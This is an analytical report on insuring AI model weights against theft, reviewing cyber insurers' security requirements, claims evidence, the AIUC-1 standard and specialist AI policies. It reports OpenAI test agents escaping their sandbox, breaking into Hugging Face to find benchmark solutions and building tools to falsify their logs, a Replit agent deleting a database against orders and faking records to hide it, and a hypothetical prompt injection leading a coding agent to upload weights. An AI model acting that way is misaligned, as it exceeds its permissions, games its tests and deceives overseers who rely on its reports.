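Cryptocurrency custodians also guard secrets that a thief can copy. Whoever has the private key to an account can move the coins in it. Crime insurers cover theft from "hot" wallets, whose keys are on computers connected to the internet. Specie insurers, who traditionally cover gold, cash and art in vaults, cover keys that the custodian keeps offline. Coinbase, a US exchange, disclosed in 2019 that it had $255 million of cover for its hot wallets, where it kept less than 2% of its customers' coins. In 2020 a rival, Gemini, set up a captive (an insurer owned by the company it insures) to provide $200 million of cover for coins held offline, because it wanted more than it could buy from commercial insurers. Insurers typically expect a custodian to keep most keys offline and to have several people or devices approve each transfer.

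Insurance for cryptocurrency custodians pays when someone takes the coins, but not when they only copy a key. The public ledger shows the transfer within minutes, and the market price determines the size of the loss. If the custodian learns that someone has copied a key but not yet used it, it can make the copy worthless by moving the coins to a new account. The owner of model weights has no such ledger or market price, and cannot make a complete stolen copy worthless.

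Trade-secret insurance is closer in subject but much less common. Crown Jewel Insurance, a US agency, sells cover for the value of a stolen trade secret and has the buyer identify and value the secret beforehand. Chubb's definition of a trade secret follows the usual legal test and covers information only if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, so a developer that guarded its weights poorly might have no trade secret to insure.

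The insurer and the owner could avoid much of the argument over what the weights are worth by agreeing on a value in advance. For example, they could set it at $200 million on the day of release and reduce it by $10 million a month as the model ages. They would need to keep it below what the owner stands to lose. If the agreed value were higher than the model's remaining earnings, the owner would be better off after a theft and would have little reason to prevent one.

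### What the attack on Hugging Face reached

Hugging Face hosts model files and datasets for many developers, so a break-in there is close to what an insurer of weights would worry about. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's solutions. They had escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

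Hugging Face's first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, mentions only a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether customers' data was affected. It published a detailed timeline on 27 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). By then it had concluded that the agents had accessed customer content in only five datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark or a related one, and that the attack had affected no other customer-facing models or datasets (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). As far as anyone has reported, the agents did not take private weights.

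Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, partly from logs it recovered from a machine the agents had used as a base. It found no bulk extraction in the logs it examined, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this does not prove nothing was taken. Rosanes reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that the agents had also spent days building tools to falsify their own activity logs. If a policy paid only on proof that somebody had copied the weights, a claim after such an attack could fail because the records were incomplete.

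It is also unclear whether cyber insurance covers an intrusion by an AI agent rather than a person. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) raises the possibility that such an event would not count as a cyber incident, and Rosanes reports that most wordings require a human attacker or malicious code that a human has deployed. Chubb's and Beazley's wordings suggest the gap is narrower. Beazley covers the use of computer systems "in an unauthorized manner", whether or not the user is a person. Chubb pays for business interruption only if there was a malicious or fraudulent act, and a lawyer could argue that an agent trying to cheat in a test had no malice. But its cover for investigation and response applies to any failure of network security. Hugging Face has not announced a claim.

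The exclusions for intentional acts in OpenAI's own liability insurance probably do not apply to what an agent chose to do, because they concern the insured company and its people. OpenAI deliberately ran the test with weakened safeguards, but it did not intend the break-in, so a negligence claim is more likely. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had warned OpenAI on 27 June about agents using an improvised message board to move through its network, and staff decided that the test could continue.

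### What should trigger payment

The trigger is the event that obliges an insurer to pay. A good trigger would be easy to verify and would occur only when the insured had suffered a real loss. Both conditions are hard to meet for model weights, as four cases show.

**An insider at a cloud host copies the weights.** Existing cyber cover handles this case best. Chubb's definition of a malicious act includes stealing data as well as gaining access without permission, so it applies even if the insider had a legitimate login. The insurer should pay for an investigation once there is reasonable suspicion of theft. Before paying the larger sums, it should require evidence that a usable copy left the host's control, such as transfer logs, a confession or a leaked file with alterations specific to that host's copy. A copy of the encrypted file should count only if the insider also obtained the key.

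**A state takes the weights and is found out two years later.** Suppose the theft happened in March 2027 and the host discovered it in March 2029. Under Chubb's terms, the 2029 policy would pay for the investigation because a senior officer found out that year, but the 2027 policy would pay for any interruption, which has to begin during the policy year. The developer's lawsuit would fall under the policy in force when the developer first made its claim, provided the theft happened after that policy's retroactive date, the earliest date from which it covers incidents. A host that changed insurers in 2028 could end up with no liability cover for the theft. A policy for weights should therefore use discovery as the trigger for every type of cover, and include thefts that happened before it began, as long as senior managers did not know about them. By the time of discovery the model will be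 two years old, so the owner's loss may be small. An insurer that paid only for that loss would have little reason to worry about what the state had done with the model in the meantime. If the policy excluded acts of war, the insurer would still have to establish who the thief was.

If three hosts each hold one piece of a model's weights and any two pieces restore them, a leak from one host harms nobody by itself. The developer has lost no sales and has no damages to sue for. Paying the full limit would be excessive, but a policy that paid nothing would give the host little reason to report the leak, and the leak matters a great deal if a second host has had one too. A better policy would pay to replace the pieces if the host reported the leak promptly. The hosts can jointly produce a new set of pieces for the same weights and delete the old ones, which makes the leaked piece useless unless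 the thief already has another from the same set. The policy would pay the full limit only if two pieces from the same set had leaked.

Replacing the pieces regularly can greatly reduce the risk of theft. If each host has a 2% chance a year of leaking its piece, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do so within a year is about 0.12%. If the hosts replace the pieces every month, a thief needs two leaks in the same month, and the chance over a year falls to about 0.01%. These figures would be far too low if the hosts used the same vulnerable software or were willing to collude. Replacing the pieces also doesn't stop a thief who breaks into two hosts at once.

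Separate policies for each host would work badly here, because after two leaks each insurer could argue that its own customer's leak was harmless and that the other one caused the loss. A single policy, bought by the weight owner and covering all the hosts, would avoid this dispute and give one insurer a reason to watch for a second leak.

**A rival imitates the model through its public interface.** The rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which developers call distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US agencies say Chinese companies are doing this to leading American models. The owner may lose a lot of business, but no custodian has failed, because the weights never left and the interface worked as designed. Better storage would not have prevented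 the loss, and an insurer that paid for it would be covering ordinary competition as well as theft. The policy's wording needs care here, because a rival that opened accounts under false names may have used the system "in an unauthorized manner", which is Beazley's phrase. A policy for weights could limit theft to cases where an outsider obtains enough of the weights to run the model.

An owner that notices a rival's model behaving much like its own may not know whether the rival copied the weights or trained a model to imitate the owner's model. The insurer would have to ask for evidence that the weights were copied and refuse claims based only on resemblance. Some owners whose weights had been stolen could not produce that evidence without access to the rival's model, and their insurers would not pay.

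## Cyber insurers' security requirements and the evidence on their effect

Cyber insurers have set security conditions for their customers for about two decades, so their record is the closest available test of whether an insurer could get custodians to protect model weights better. The comparison is imperfect because cyber insurers mostly cover ordinary companies against criminals who want money, while the custodian of a leading model also has to worry about states that want that model's weights.

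Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law, the first in the United States to require companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. People who learned of a breach could sue, and insurers began to cover the cost. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, cite a 2015 study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a round table on speeding up the market's growth. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security controls worked, offer discounts for them, and update their requirements every year, far faster than a regulator could.

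Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that the cyber insurance market has grown, but that the insurance helps companies pay for incidents and avoid liability for them while doing little to make their systems safer. Whether they are right depends on what insurers check, what they require, and whether anyone's security has improved as a result.

### What cyber insurers check

Cyber insurers rely on long forms with questions about a company's encryption, its logins, its plans for responding to an attack and how fast it patches (installs fixes for software flaws). A form is cheap and covers the whole company, but companies tend to answer yes or no when the accurate answer is "mostly". Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a company that uses multi-factor authentication (MFA) but forgets to turn it on for some old accounts. MFA requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as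 a password.

Insurers can also scan a customer's systems from outside. A scan finds web and mail servers, services left open to the internet and software missing the latest patches, and it doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. It doesn't reach anything behind those machines, which is where model weights ought to be. Woods and Seymour (2024), both affiliated with the cyber insurer Coalition, describe the choice in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* as one between good data about part of a network and poor data about all of it.

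An insurer that repeats its scans during the policy year can learn of a new flaw before the next application. After an attack, insurers often supply the lawyers and investigators, and some settle incidents without a formal claim.

### How ransomware made MFA a condition of cover

For years insurers had little financial reason to examine applicants' security more closely, and could tolerate a poor application form. In 2017 US cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premiums in claims, according to figures Trout collected, below the usual target of 40% to 60%.

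Marsh McLennan's 2023 study *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* reports that ransomware attacks became so frequent and severe from 2019 that some organisations found cyber cover nearly impossible to buy. Marsh McLennan owns one of the largest insurance brokers and advises companies on security controls, so it gains when they take insurance and those controls seriously. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers.

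Insurers also became more selective. Marsh listed 12 controls that companies needed, and a company that fell short on any of them risked being refused coverage. The list included multi-factor authentication (MFA), tested backups, regular patching, staff training, and endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. By 2022 most insurers would not sell a cyber policy to a company without MFA. MFA was a natural choice because many attackers get in with a stolen password and insurers can ask about MFA in one line of a form.

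Insurers seem to have misjudged ransomware, and the pandemic then made the mistake more expensive. Trout treats the losses of 2020 and 2021 as a side effect of the pandemic, which sent staff home to work on poorly protected connections. He thinks insurers failed to foresee a pandemic more than they misjudged cyber risk. This is probably part of the explanation, but Marsh McLennan, like Schwarcz and Wolff, dates the rise in ransomware to 2019, before the pandemic.

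Prices later fell, and by Trout's account premiums and loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) have returned to about their pre-pandemic levels. Economic theory suggests that insurers should then relax their security conditions too, because they can insist on them when cover is scarce but are reluctant to turn customers away when competition is strong. The evidence on whether this happened is indirect. In 2023, Marsh McLennan still described its 12 controls as a minimum requirement. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk*, which covers a 2025 update of the Marsh study, puts the share of organisations using MFA at 90% to 100%.

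Companies evidently did not drop MFA when cover became cheaper, which is unsurprising, since most of the trouble of MFA comes in setting it up. The figure is weaker evidence of how closely insurers still check. Once nearly every applicant can answer yes, asking about MFA no longer helps an insurer tell a careful company from a careless one. The remaining differences are in how well companies have set it up, which is hard to capture on a form.

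### What happened when an answer was wrong

International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer, applied to Travelers for a cyber insurance policy in early 2022. Hackers had broken into ICS in December 2020 with an administrator's username and password. ICS told Travelers about that attack and said it had since improved its security, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). Travelers asked whether ICS required multifactor authentication (MFA) "for administrative or privileged access", and ICS answered yes.

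The policy, worth $1 million according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), began on 4 April. In May ransomware attackers got into ICS's servers. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used MFA to protect only its firewall. On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, or cancel it as though it had never existed.

No judge decided whether ICS's answer was false. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that on 26 August the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, and each agreed to pay its own legal costs. The law firm Taft, in *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, had doubted that Travelers would easily persuade a jury. The question on the form did not mention servers, and ICS had MFA in at least one place.

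The case gave other companies a reason to answer carefully. It may also have weakened insurers' reasons to check the answers before a claim, since they can go through them afterwards, when the security failure has already happened. The two companies also agreed that nobody could claim under the policy, so a developer that counted on its inference partner's insurance could lose its main source of compensation because the partner had filled in a form wrongly. The developer would do better to have someone check the answers before it hands over the weights.

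### Which controls go with fewer claims

In the 2023 study, Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers on a self-assessment form with its US clients' claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the likelihood of an incident at companies without the control by the likelihood at companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

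| What the company said it did | Ratio | Share of companies saying yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforces secure settings on its systems automatically | 5.58 | 96% |
| Manages staff's administrator rights on their own computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Runs advanced security software on its computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Aims to patch high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Tests staff with fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
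| Aims to patch critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

These differences are large, but the controls may not have caused all of them. Marsh McLennan looked at each control separately, although companies that have one tend to have others. The top result rests on the 4% of companies that did not enforce secure settings automatically, and a company that skips something nearly everyone does is probably careless in other ways. The ratio for patching critical flaws quickly is lower than the ratio for high-severity flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. This is probably because the few companies that also hurry to patch high-severity flaws are unusually well run.

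MFA did surprisingly badly. Companies that required it for remote logins did somewhat better than those that did not, with a ratio of 1.25. The ratio was 0.85 for administrators' accounts, which means that companies with MFA there were about 18% more likely to have an incident, and 0.84 for access to the most sensitive data. Only companies that required MFA in all three places did clearly better, with a ratio of 1.44. MFA does not invite attacks, so the ratios below 1 must have another cause, such as companies adopting MFA because they are attractive targets or have already been attacked.

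MFA looks far more effective in studies of single accounts. Woods and Seymour cite research on Microsoft accounts in which MFA cut the risk of a break-in by 99%. Part of the gap arises because a company has many accounts and may not protect them all. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1% chance a year of being broken into without MFA and a 0.01% chance with it. If MFA protects every account, the chance that an attacker gets into at least one is about 10% a year. If the company forgets 20 old accounts, the chance rises to about 26%, but the company would still answer yes on the insurer's form.

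Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven by academics, that tested 128 security measures in total. The studies were too different to average, so they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top. Reducing the attack surface, the number of places where an outsider could try to get in, came first, and fast patching came second. In data from the insurer Coalition, for example, customers running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim, and customers with at least one unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely.

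These findings are more convincing than the MFA results because outside scans and companies' own answers agree. They also explain why insurers charge by size. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only 3% more. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re likewise found that revenue predicted claims best. Pricing by revenue is therefore a sensible way for an insurer to predict its losses, but it does not reward better security.

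These comparisons can easily mislead. In the review, 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help a company restore its files, so the better explanation, as Woods and Seymour say, is that companies with MFA tend to be better prepared in general. This may also be why many other controls seem to prevent claims.

Marsh McLennan's 2025 update compared self-assessments from thousands of organisations with claims. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), how widely and how well an organisation used its tools now mattered more than whether it had them. Reinsurance News reported that each extra 25% of computers covered by EDR was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If the steps compound, full coverage would mean a likelihood about a third lower than no coverage. Phishing-resistant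 MFA was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than ordinary MFA. These effects are much smaller than the ratios in the earlier study, and are probably closer to what a single policy condition can achieve.

### A study that tried to isolate the cause

Companies often improve their security after an attack, so in a simple comparison the best-protected companies can appear to be the most attacked. In *SoK*, a paper on measuring cyber risk, Woods and Böhme warn that such comparisons give spurious results. For example, one study of US hospitals found that those that spent more on security had more breaches. Another US study, which counted spending before a breach separately, found that hospitals that had invested early were less likely to have one later.

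Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, used an official survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021. Firms had to answer it by law, and 2,020 of 2,500 did. The survey covered 20 controls and asked whether the firm had dealt with a cyberattack in the past 12 months. They analysed the 993 firms that knew about security guidelines the Israeli government had published in June 2017.

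Firms with more controls reported more attacks, as one would expect if companies buy security after being attacked. To address this, the economists used an instrumental variable, something that affects how many controls a firm has but is not otherwise connected with attacks. They used full implementation of the guidelines as the instrument, because a firm that had fully implemented them probably adopted its controls before the period the survey covered.

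In the raw figures, the 384 firms that had fully implemented the guidelines had 15.8 of the 20 controls on average, and 42% of them had dealt with an attack. The other 609 firms averaged 14.7 controls, and 49% had dealt with one. The difference in attacks works out to roughly six percentage points per control. After allowing for size, industry and use of cloud services, the economists estimated that adopting six basic controls (strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, supported software and encryption) cut the chance of an attack from 80% to 42% for the firms most at risk. They estimated that having 18 controls instead of 13 cut it from 81% to 58% for large firms that used cloud services.

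This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but the estimated effect of the extra controls includes everything else that came with implementing the guidelines. The guidelines are more than 140 pages long, and a firm that works through them probably also has better staff and more attentive managers. If those also prevent attacks, the true effect of the controls is smaller. The survey also counted attempted attacks that firms had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the firms that dealt with an attack reported harm. Gandal and colleagues do not claim to know the effect of any single control, so their work can't settle whether insurers were right to insist on MFA.

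The Israeli firms were following government guidelines, not insurers' demands. Even the firms that claimed to have followed the guidelines fully had only about one more security control than the others. An insurer that can refuse cover should have more influence over a company than voluntary guidelines do, but this study does not test that.

### What lawyers keep out of the record

According to Schwarcz and Wolff, lawyers keep the findings about a breach out of later lawsuits. They do this by relying on legal privilege, which in the United States generally stops the other side from obtaining a company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers. If the lawyers hire the investigators, they can argue that the investigators' findings are privileged too. This argument is safer if few people see the findings, and safest if nobody writes them down.

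An insurer may therefore know that a customer said it used MFA and that somebody broke in, but not whether the intruder used an account without MFA, got past MFA, or came in some other way. This helps explain why Marsh McLennan compared claims with application answers, a method that requires no investigation reports. It can show which answers go with fewer claims, but not why a control failed in the companies that had it.

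The loss of information would matter more for thefts of weights than for ordinary breaches. An insurer with thousands of ransomware claims can find patterns without understanding any single case. Thefts of weights are so rare that an insurer might see two or three in a decade, and it would learn nearly everything from the investigators' reports. A policy could require the custodian to give the insurer a written account of how the thief got in, but the developer's lawyers might obtain that account and use it against the custodian, which would give the custodian a reason to keep it vague.

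Schwarcz and Wolff also blame the lack of public reporting. For two decades US law required companies to report breaches of personal data but few other incidents. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government. They think Congress could have done this 20 years earlier if officials had not assumed that insurers would collect the data.

Other research on insurers' advice is similarly discouraging. Trout quotes a 2021 study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, which concluded that new technology and data had changed how cyber insurers advertise, assess and price risk, but had only a minimal and "largely symbolic" effect on the insurers' behaviour. Trout also cites earlier work by Talesh on employment liability insurers, which mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on making workplaces fairer. Such insurers help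 customers produce policies and records that look good in court but may not make anyone safer.

### Whether insurers caused the improvement

People on both sides of this debate tend to conflate three propositions: that insured companies are more secure, that certain controls reduce insurance claims, and that insurers caused companies to adopt those controls. A company could buy insurance, have good controls and suffer few attacks even if the insurer had no influence on its security.

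None of these studies shows that insured companies are more secure than uninsured ones. Neither Marsh McLennan nor Coalition can compare the two groups, because claims data exist only for companies with policies. Even if insured companies were safer, the reason might be that insurers turn away careless ones. Turning away a careless company makes the insurer's customers safer on average, but it reduces harm only if the company then improves its security to get cover.

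There is fairly good evidence that some controls reduce claims, especially fast patching and exposing fewer services to the internet. The evidence is weaker for company-wide MFA, the control insurers have pushed hardest. Marsh McLennan notes that before its 2023 study, most insurers stressed EDR, MFA and control over administrators' accounts. In the study, EDR and control over administrators' accounts did well and MFA did poorly, while automatic enforcement of secure settings, which insurers had not stressed, ranked first. This supports Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls to demand.

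The evidence that insurers caused companies to adopt the controls is mostly timing. Insurers made MFA a condition after the ransomware losses began, companies that lacked it struggled to buy cover, and within a few years nearly every company in Marsh's data had it. The insurers' demands probably had some effect, but ransomware also frightened companies directly, and software suppliers and governments were urging everyone to use MFA in the same years. Marsh McLennan said in 2023 that many companies had been slow to adopt some of the 12 controls, although their insurance depended on them. Fewer than a quarter aimed to patch high-severity flaws within a week.

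A natural experiment could separate these causes. Cyber policies usually last a year and renew at different times, so a company that renewed in January 2021 might have faced the MFA requirement months before a similar company that renewed in December. If the January group adopted MFA earlier and then had fewer break-ins in the months between, the insurers' condition would be the likely reason, because both groups faced the same attackers and read the same news. Insurers and brokers hold the records needed for this comparison, but none of the studies above makes it. The 18 studies in Woods and Seymour's review relate controls to incidents and do not address why companies adopted the controls.

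As a rough calculation, suppose that 40% of companies used MFA broadly before insurers required it, that 95% did afterwards, and that insurers caused the whole increase. If Marsh McLennan's ratio of 1.44 were entirely the effect of MFA, the average company's chance of a claim would fall by about 19%. If half the difference between companies with and without MFA arose because those with it were better run, the chance would fall by about 10%. Either reduction would be worthwhile but far smaller than officials hoped for in 2012, and moral hazard might cancel some of it.

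### When a condition works better than a price

Trout accepts much of Schwarcz and Wolff's account of prices but replies that insurers have other tools, such as refusing to cover a company that lacks a certain control. In a separate article, he points out that cyber insurers eventually agreed to require multi-factor authentication (MFA) and endpoint detection and response (EDR). He takes this as proof that lasting safeguards can be found even when attackers keep changing their methods. His employer sells AI insurance on similar terms.

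An insurer needs to know less to require a control than to offer a discount for it. Suppose a control costs a company $50,000 a year and would cut its expected claims by $80,000. A discount would have to exceed $50,000 to cover the company's cost, so the insurer has to estimate the reduction in claims well enough to offer that much without losing money. If it makes the control a condition of cover, it needs only to be confident that the control is worth having. The company then compares the $50,000 with the value of being insured at all, which may be far higher, for instance if its largest customer will not deal with an uninsured supplier.

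Insurers still have to check that companies meet their conditions, as Travelers found. The evidence above suggests that the details of a control matter more than whether a company has it. Woods and Seymour conclude that governments are unlikely to reduce risk by mandating specific controls, and the same reasoning applies to insurers. The Israeli results are more encouraging, since even basic controls seemed to help when firms adopted several together. Overall, the evidence suggests that a list of required controls can bring the worst-protected companies up to a basic level but does little for companies that already meet the list's requirements. Trout recommends that AI insurers start by raising the minimum level of security.

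A custodian of leading weights already far exceeds the minimum security that cyber insurers require, and its likely thieves are more skilled than the criminals behind most cyber claims. Woods and Seymour cite research on Google accounts in which MFA using a person's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks. An insurer of weights would face almost entirely targeted attacks, and would have to set conditions on how a custodian uses its security controls and send someone to check.

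An insurer would have to keep rewriting its security requirements. The advanced security software that performed so well in Marsh McLennan's study was the kind companies used in 2020 and 2021. According to a note in the study, newer kinds of tool had already replaced it by the time the study was published in 2023.

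## What AI insurers cover and check today

An insurer can set security conditions only for companies it is willing to cover. General insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI, while a few specialists have begun to sell policies for it. Before cover starts, the specialists mostly test what a customer's model produces and seldom check how well the model is protected.

### General insurers withdraw

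Many US insurers build their policies on standard wordings from Verisk, a data company. Verisk's optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. A narrower form removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, has a broader exclusion for its management and professional liability policies. This exclusion, which it calls absolute, rules out claims based on any use, deployment or development of AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG had no immediate plan to use its own.

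*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risk. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions (E&O) policies, and that most of the brokers' clients had not checked what cover they still had.

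How much coverage these clauses remove depends largely on the words "arising out of", which US courts usually read broadly. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) cites a McKinsey finding that 88% of organisations regularly use AI, so almost any business could have a claim with some connection to it.

For a custodian of model weights, the connection is much closer. Suppose criminals steal a model from a host and use it to shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient is injured. The host's mistake was guarding a server badly, but its general liability insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. Berkley's wording would be worse for an inference partner, because the partner's whole business is deploying AI. A professional liability policy with that clause might not even cover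 what the partner owes the developer.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, treats insurers' withdrawal from AI as an economic problem and proposes four policies to build up an AI insurance market. The withdrawal is also a security problem, because an insurer that has excluded AI has no reason to inspect a custodian of model weights.

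### AI losses hidden in older policies

Insurers that have not excluded AI may be covering it unintentionally. The most detailed account of this silent cover is in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market. Four of its authors, including Trout, work for AIUC, and others work for insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Only Trout endorses every claim in it.

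By one estimate, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention AI as of March 2026. Leung and colleagues found such silence in only about 9% of their pairings of threats and products, but they counted every product equally, and companies hold far more ordinary cyber and liability policies than AI policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) also reports that most insurers are silent on AI and that no clear standard exists yet.

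Silent cover is about the worst arrangement for safety, because it can create moral hazard while the insurer has neither asked about AI risks nor charged for them.

Underwriters may also overestimate how well their policyholders manage AI risk. In a survey of members of the Lloyd's Market Association, 94% of whom were underwriters, nearly half thought their policyholders managed it adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues see a "significant disconnect", but accept that underwriters may have picked better-run clients. The survey questions also differed, and a company could manage a few chatbots adequately without a mature system for agents. The gap therefore suggests overconfidence but doesn't show how large it is.

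Trout and colleagues regard exclusions as a healthy correction to this, because agents pose different risks from those that older policies were priced for. An employee can fall for a phishing email, but a model update can change how agents behave for thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues object to exclusions only when nobody offers explicit cover in their place.

### What the specialists sell

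AIUC, Armilla and Munich Re sell three of the best-known specialist products. The table lists the terms they have publicised, but individual contracts can differ.

| Product | What triggers payment | Limit | Who bears the risk | What is tested first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIUC | An AI agent causes a loss, for example by inventing facts or leaking data | Up to $50 million | Insurers for whom AIUC arranges the policies | The agent and the company, against the AIUC-1 standard |
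| Armilla | Somebody sues because an AI system performed worse than expected | Up to $25 million | Underwriters at Lloyd's, including Chaucer | The system's performance |
| Munich Re's aiSure | A model misses a level of performance that its seller guaranteed | Agreed for each contract | Munich Re | The model and the evidence for its performance |

Armilla's chief executive explained what triggers its coverage using the example of a chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time when Armilla assessed it and 85% later. A court claim caused by the decline could be covered, but a claim about an error within the expected 5% might not be. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold aiSure, its insurance for AI performance, since 2018. For example, a seller of fraud-detection software might promise its customers that the software will catch 97% of fraudulent payments. If it catches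 94%, the seller owes them compensation and Munich Re reimburses the seller.

A theft of weights would not set off either of these triggers. The developer's copy works as well after the theft as before, so the model has not underperformed and no guarantee has failed. AIUC's cover is broader, but it applies to harm done by the customer's own agent, and a thief's copy would hardly count as one. No AI insurer is known to sell a policy that names the theft of weights.

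One kind of theft might still be covered. Suppose an inference partner uses a coding agent to maintain its servers, and an attacker hides instructions in a file the agent reads. If the agent follows them and uploads the weights, an insurer that covers agent failures would find the claim hard to refuse, because the agent caused the loss.

Trout and colleagues describe two incidents that make the example plausible. In the first, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. In the second, an autonomous agent exploited a flaw in Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, and within two hours could read and change its database. A policy written for agents would probably cover the first kind of incident if the agent belonged to the customer, but the second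 is an outside break-in, which falls under cyber insurance.

### One company's AIUC-1 audit

AIUC released AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in mid-2025. It also sells the insurance that goes with the standard, so it gains when companies seek the certificate and when insurers accept it. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, an outside summary of the January 2026 version, lists 49 controls under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

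Suppose a company sells an agent that answers bank customers' questions and can move money between their accounts. An auditor first checks the company's documents. The company must have rules for handling customers' data, a named person responsible for each important change, and written plans for security breaches, harmful answers and hallucinations. The plans must say who is responsible and, where needed, bring in outside help, including insurers.

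The auditor then looks for working safeguards. The agent should see only the data its task requires, and filters should block malicious requests before the model processes them. The company must also keep logs of what the agent did, which an insurer would need to settle a claim.

Outside testers attack the agent too. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, notes that documents alone cannot satisfy the security, safety and reliability parts of AIUC-1. The testers might try to persuade the agent to reveal another customer's balance, give investment advice it is not supposed to give, or make an unauthorised transfer. For five of the 49 controls, outside testers must repeat their tests at least every three months.

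Quarterly tests improve on the yearly forms used in cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a twelve-month policy but only about 70% between quarterly tests.

None of the controls in LatticeFlow's summary mentions model weights. The 12 safety controls and four reliability controls all concern what a system produces or does. The following controls come closest to the security of weights.

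| Control | What it requires | How it bears on weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B008 | Encryption, access controls and authorisation where the model runs | Protects weights directly if the company hosts the model |
| B007 | Limits on users' and administrators' access | Leaves fewer insiders able to reach the file |
| B006 | Limits on what agents can reach and do | Could stop a hijacked agent from copying the file |
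| E009 | Continuous monitoring of third parties' access | Could reveal a contractor misusing a login |
| E011 | A record of every place where data is processed | May help to show which sites hold a copy |
| B004 | Measures against scraping of the public interface | Hinders imitation of the model, not theft of the file |

A004, a control on trade secrets, covers only secrets that an AI system reveals in its answers. In LatticeFlow's summary, the most relevant control, B008, does not specify how capable an attacker the measures must stop, so a custodian at RAND's SL2 could meet it as easily as one at SL4.

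Six controls require testing by outsiders, covering hostile inputs, harmful answers, out-of-scope answers, customer-defined risks, hallucinations and tool use. None of them requires testers to try to steal the model.

This is a sensible choice for the companies the standard was written for, because most makers of agents rent access to a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and never hold its weights. The audited company in the example would meet its obligations by checking its supplier's security (control E006). The auditor would learn about the custodian only from its answers to the audited company's questions, and a small customer can't expect detailed answers from a leading laboratory.

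In a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, AIUC recommended that functionally independent people review an institution's AI systems. It recommended outside assessors where the institution lacked the competence, independence or access to evidence to do the review itself. If insurers applied that rule to model weights, they would need auditors inside the laboratories and hosting companies.

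### Whether the tests are good enough to price a policy

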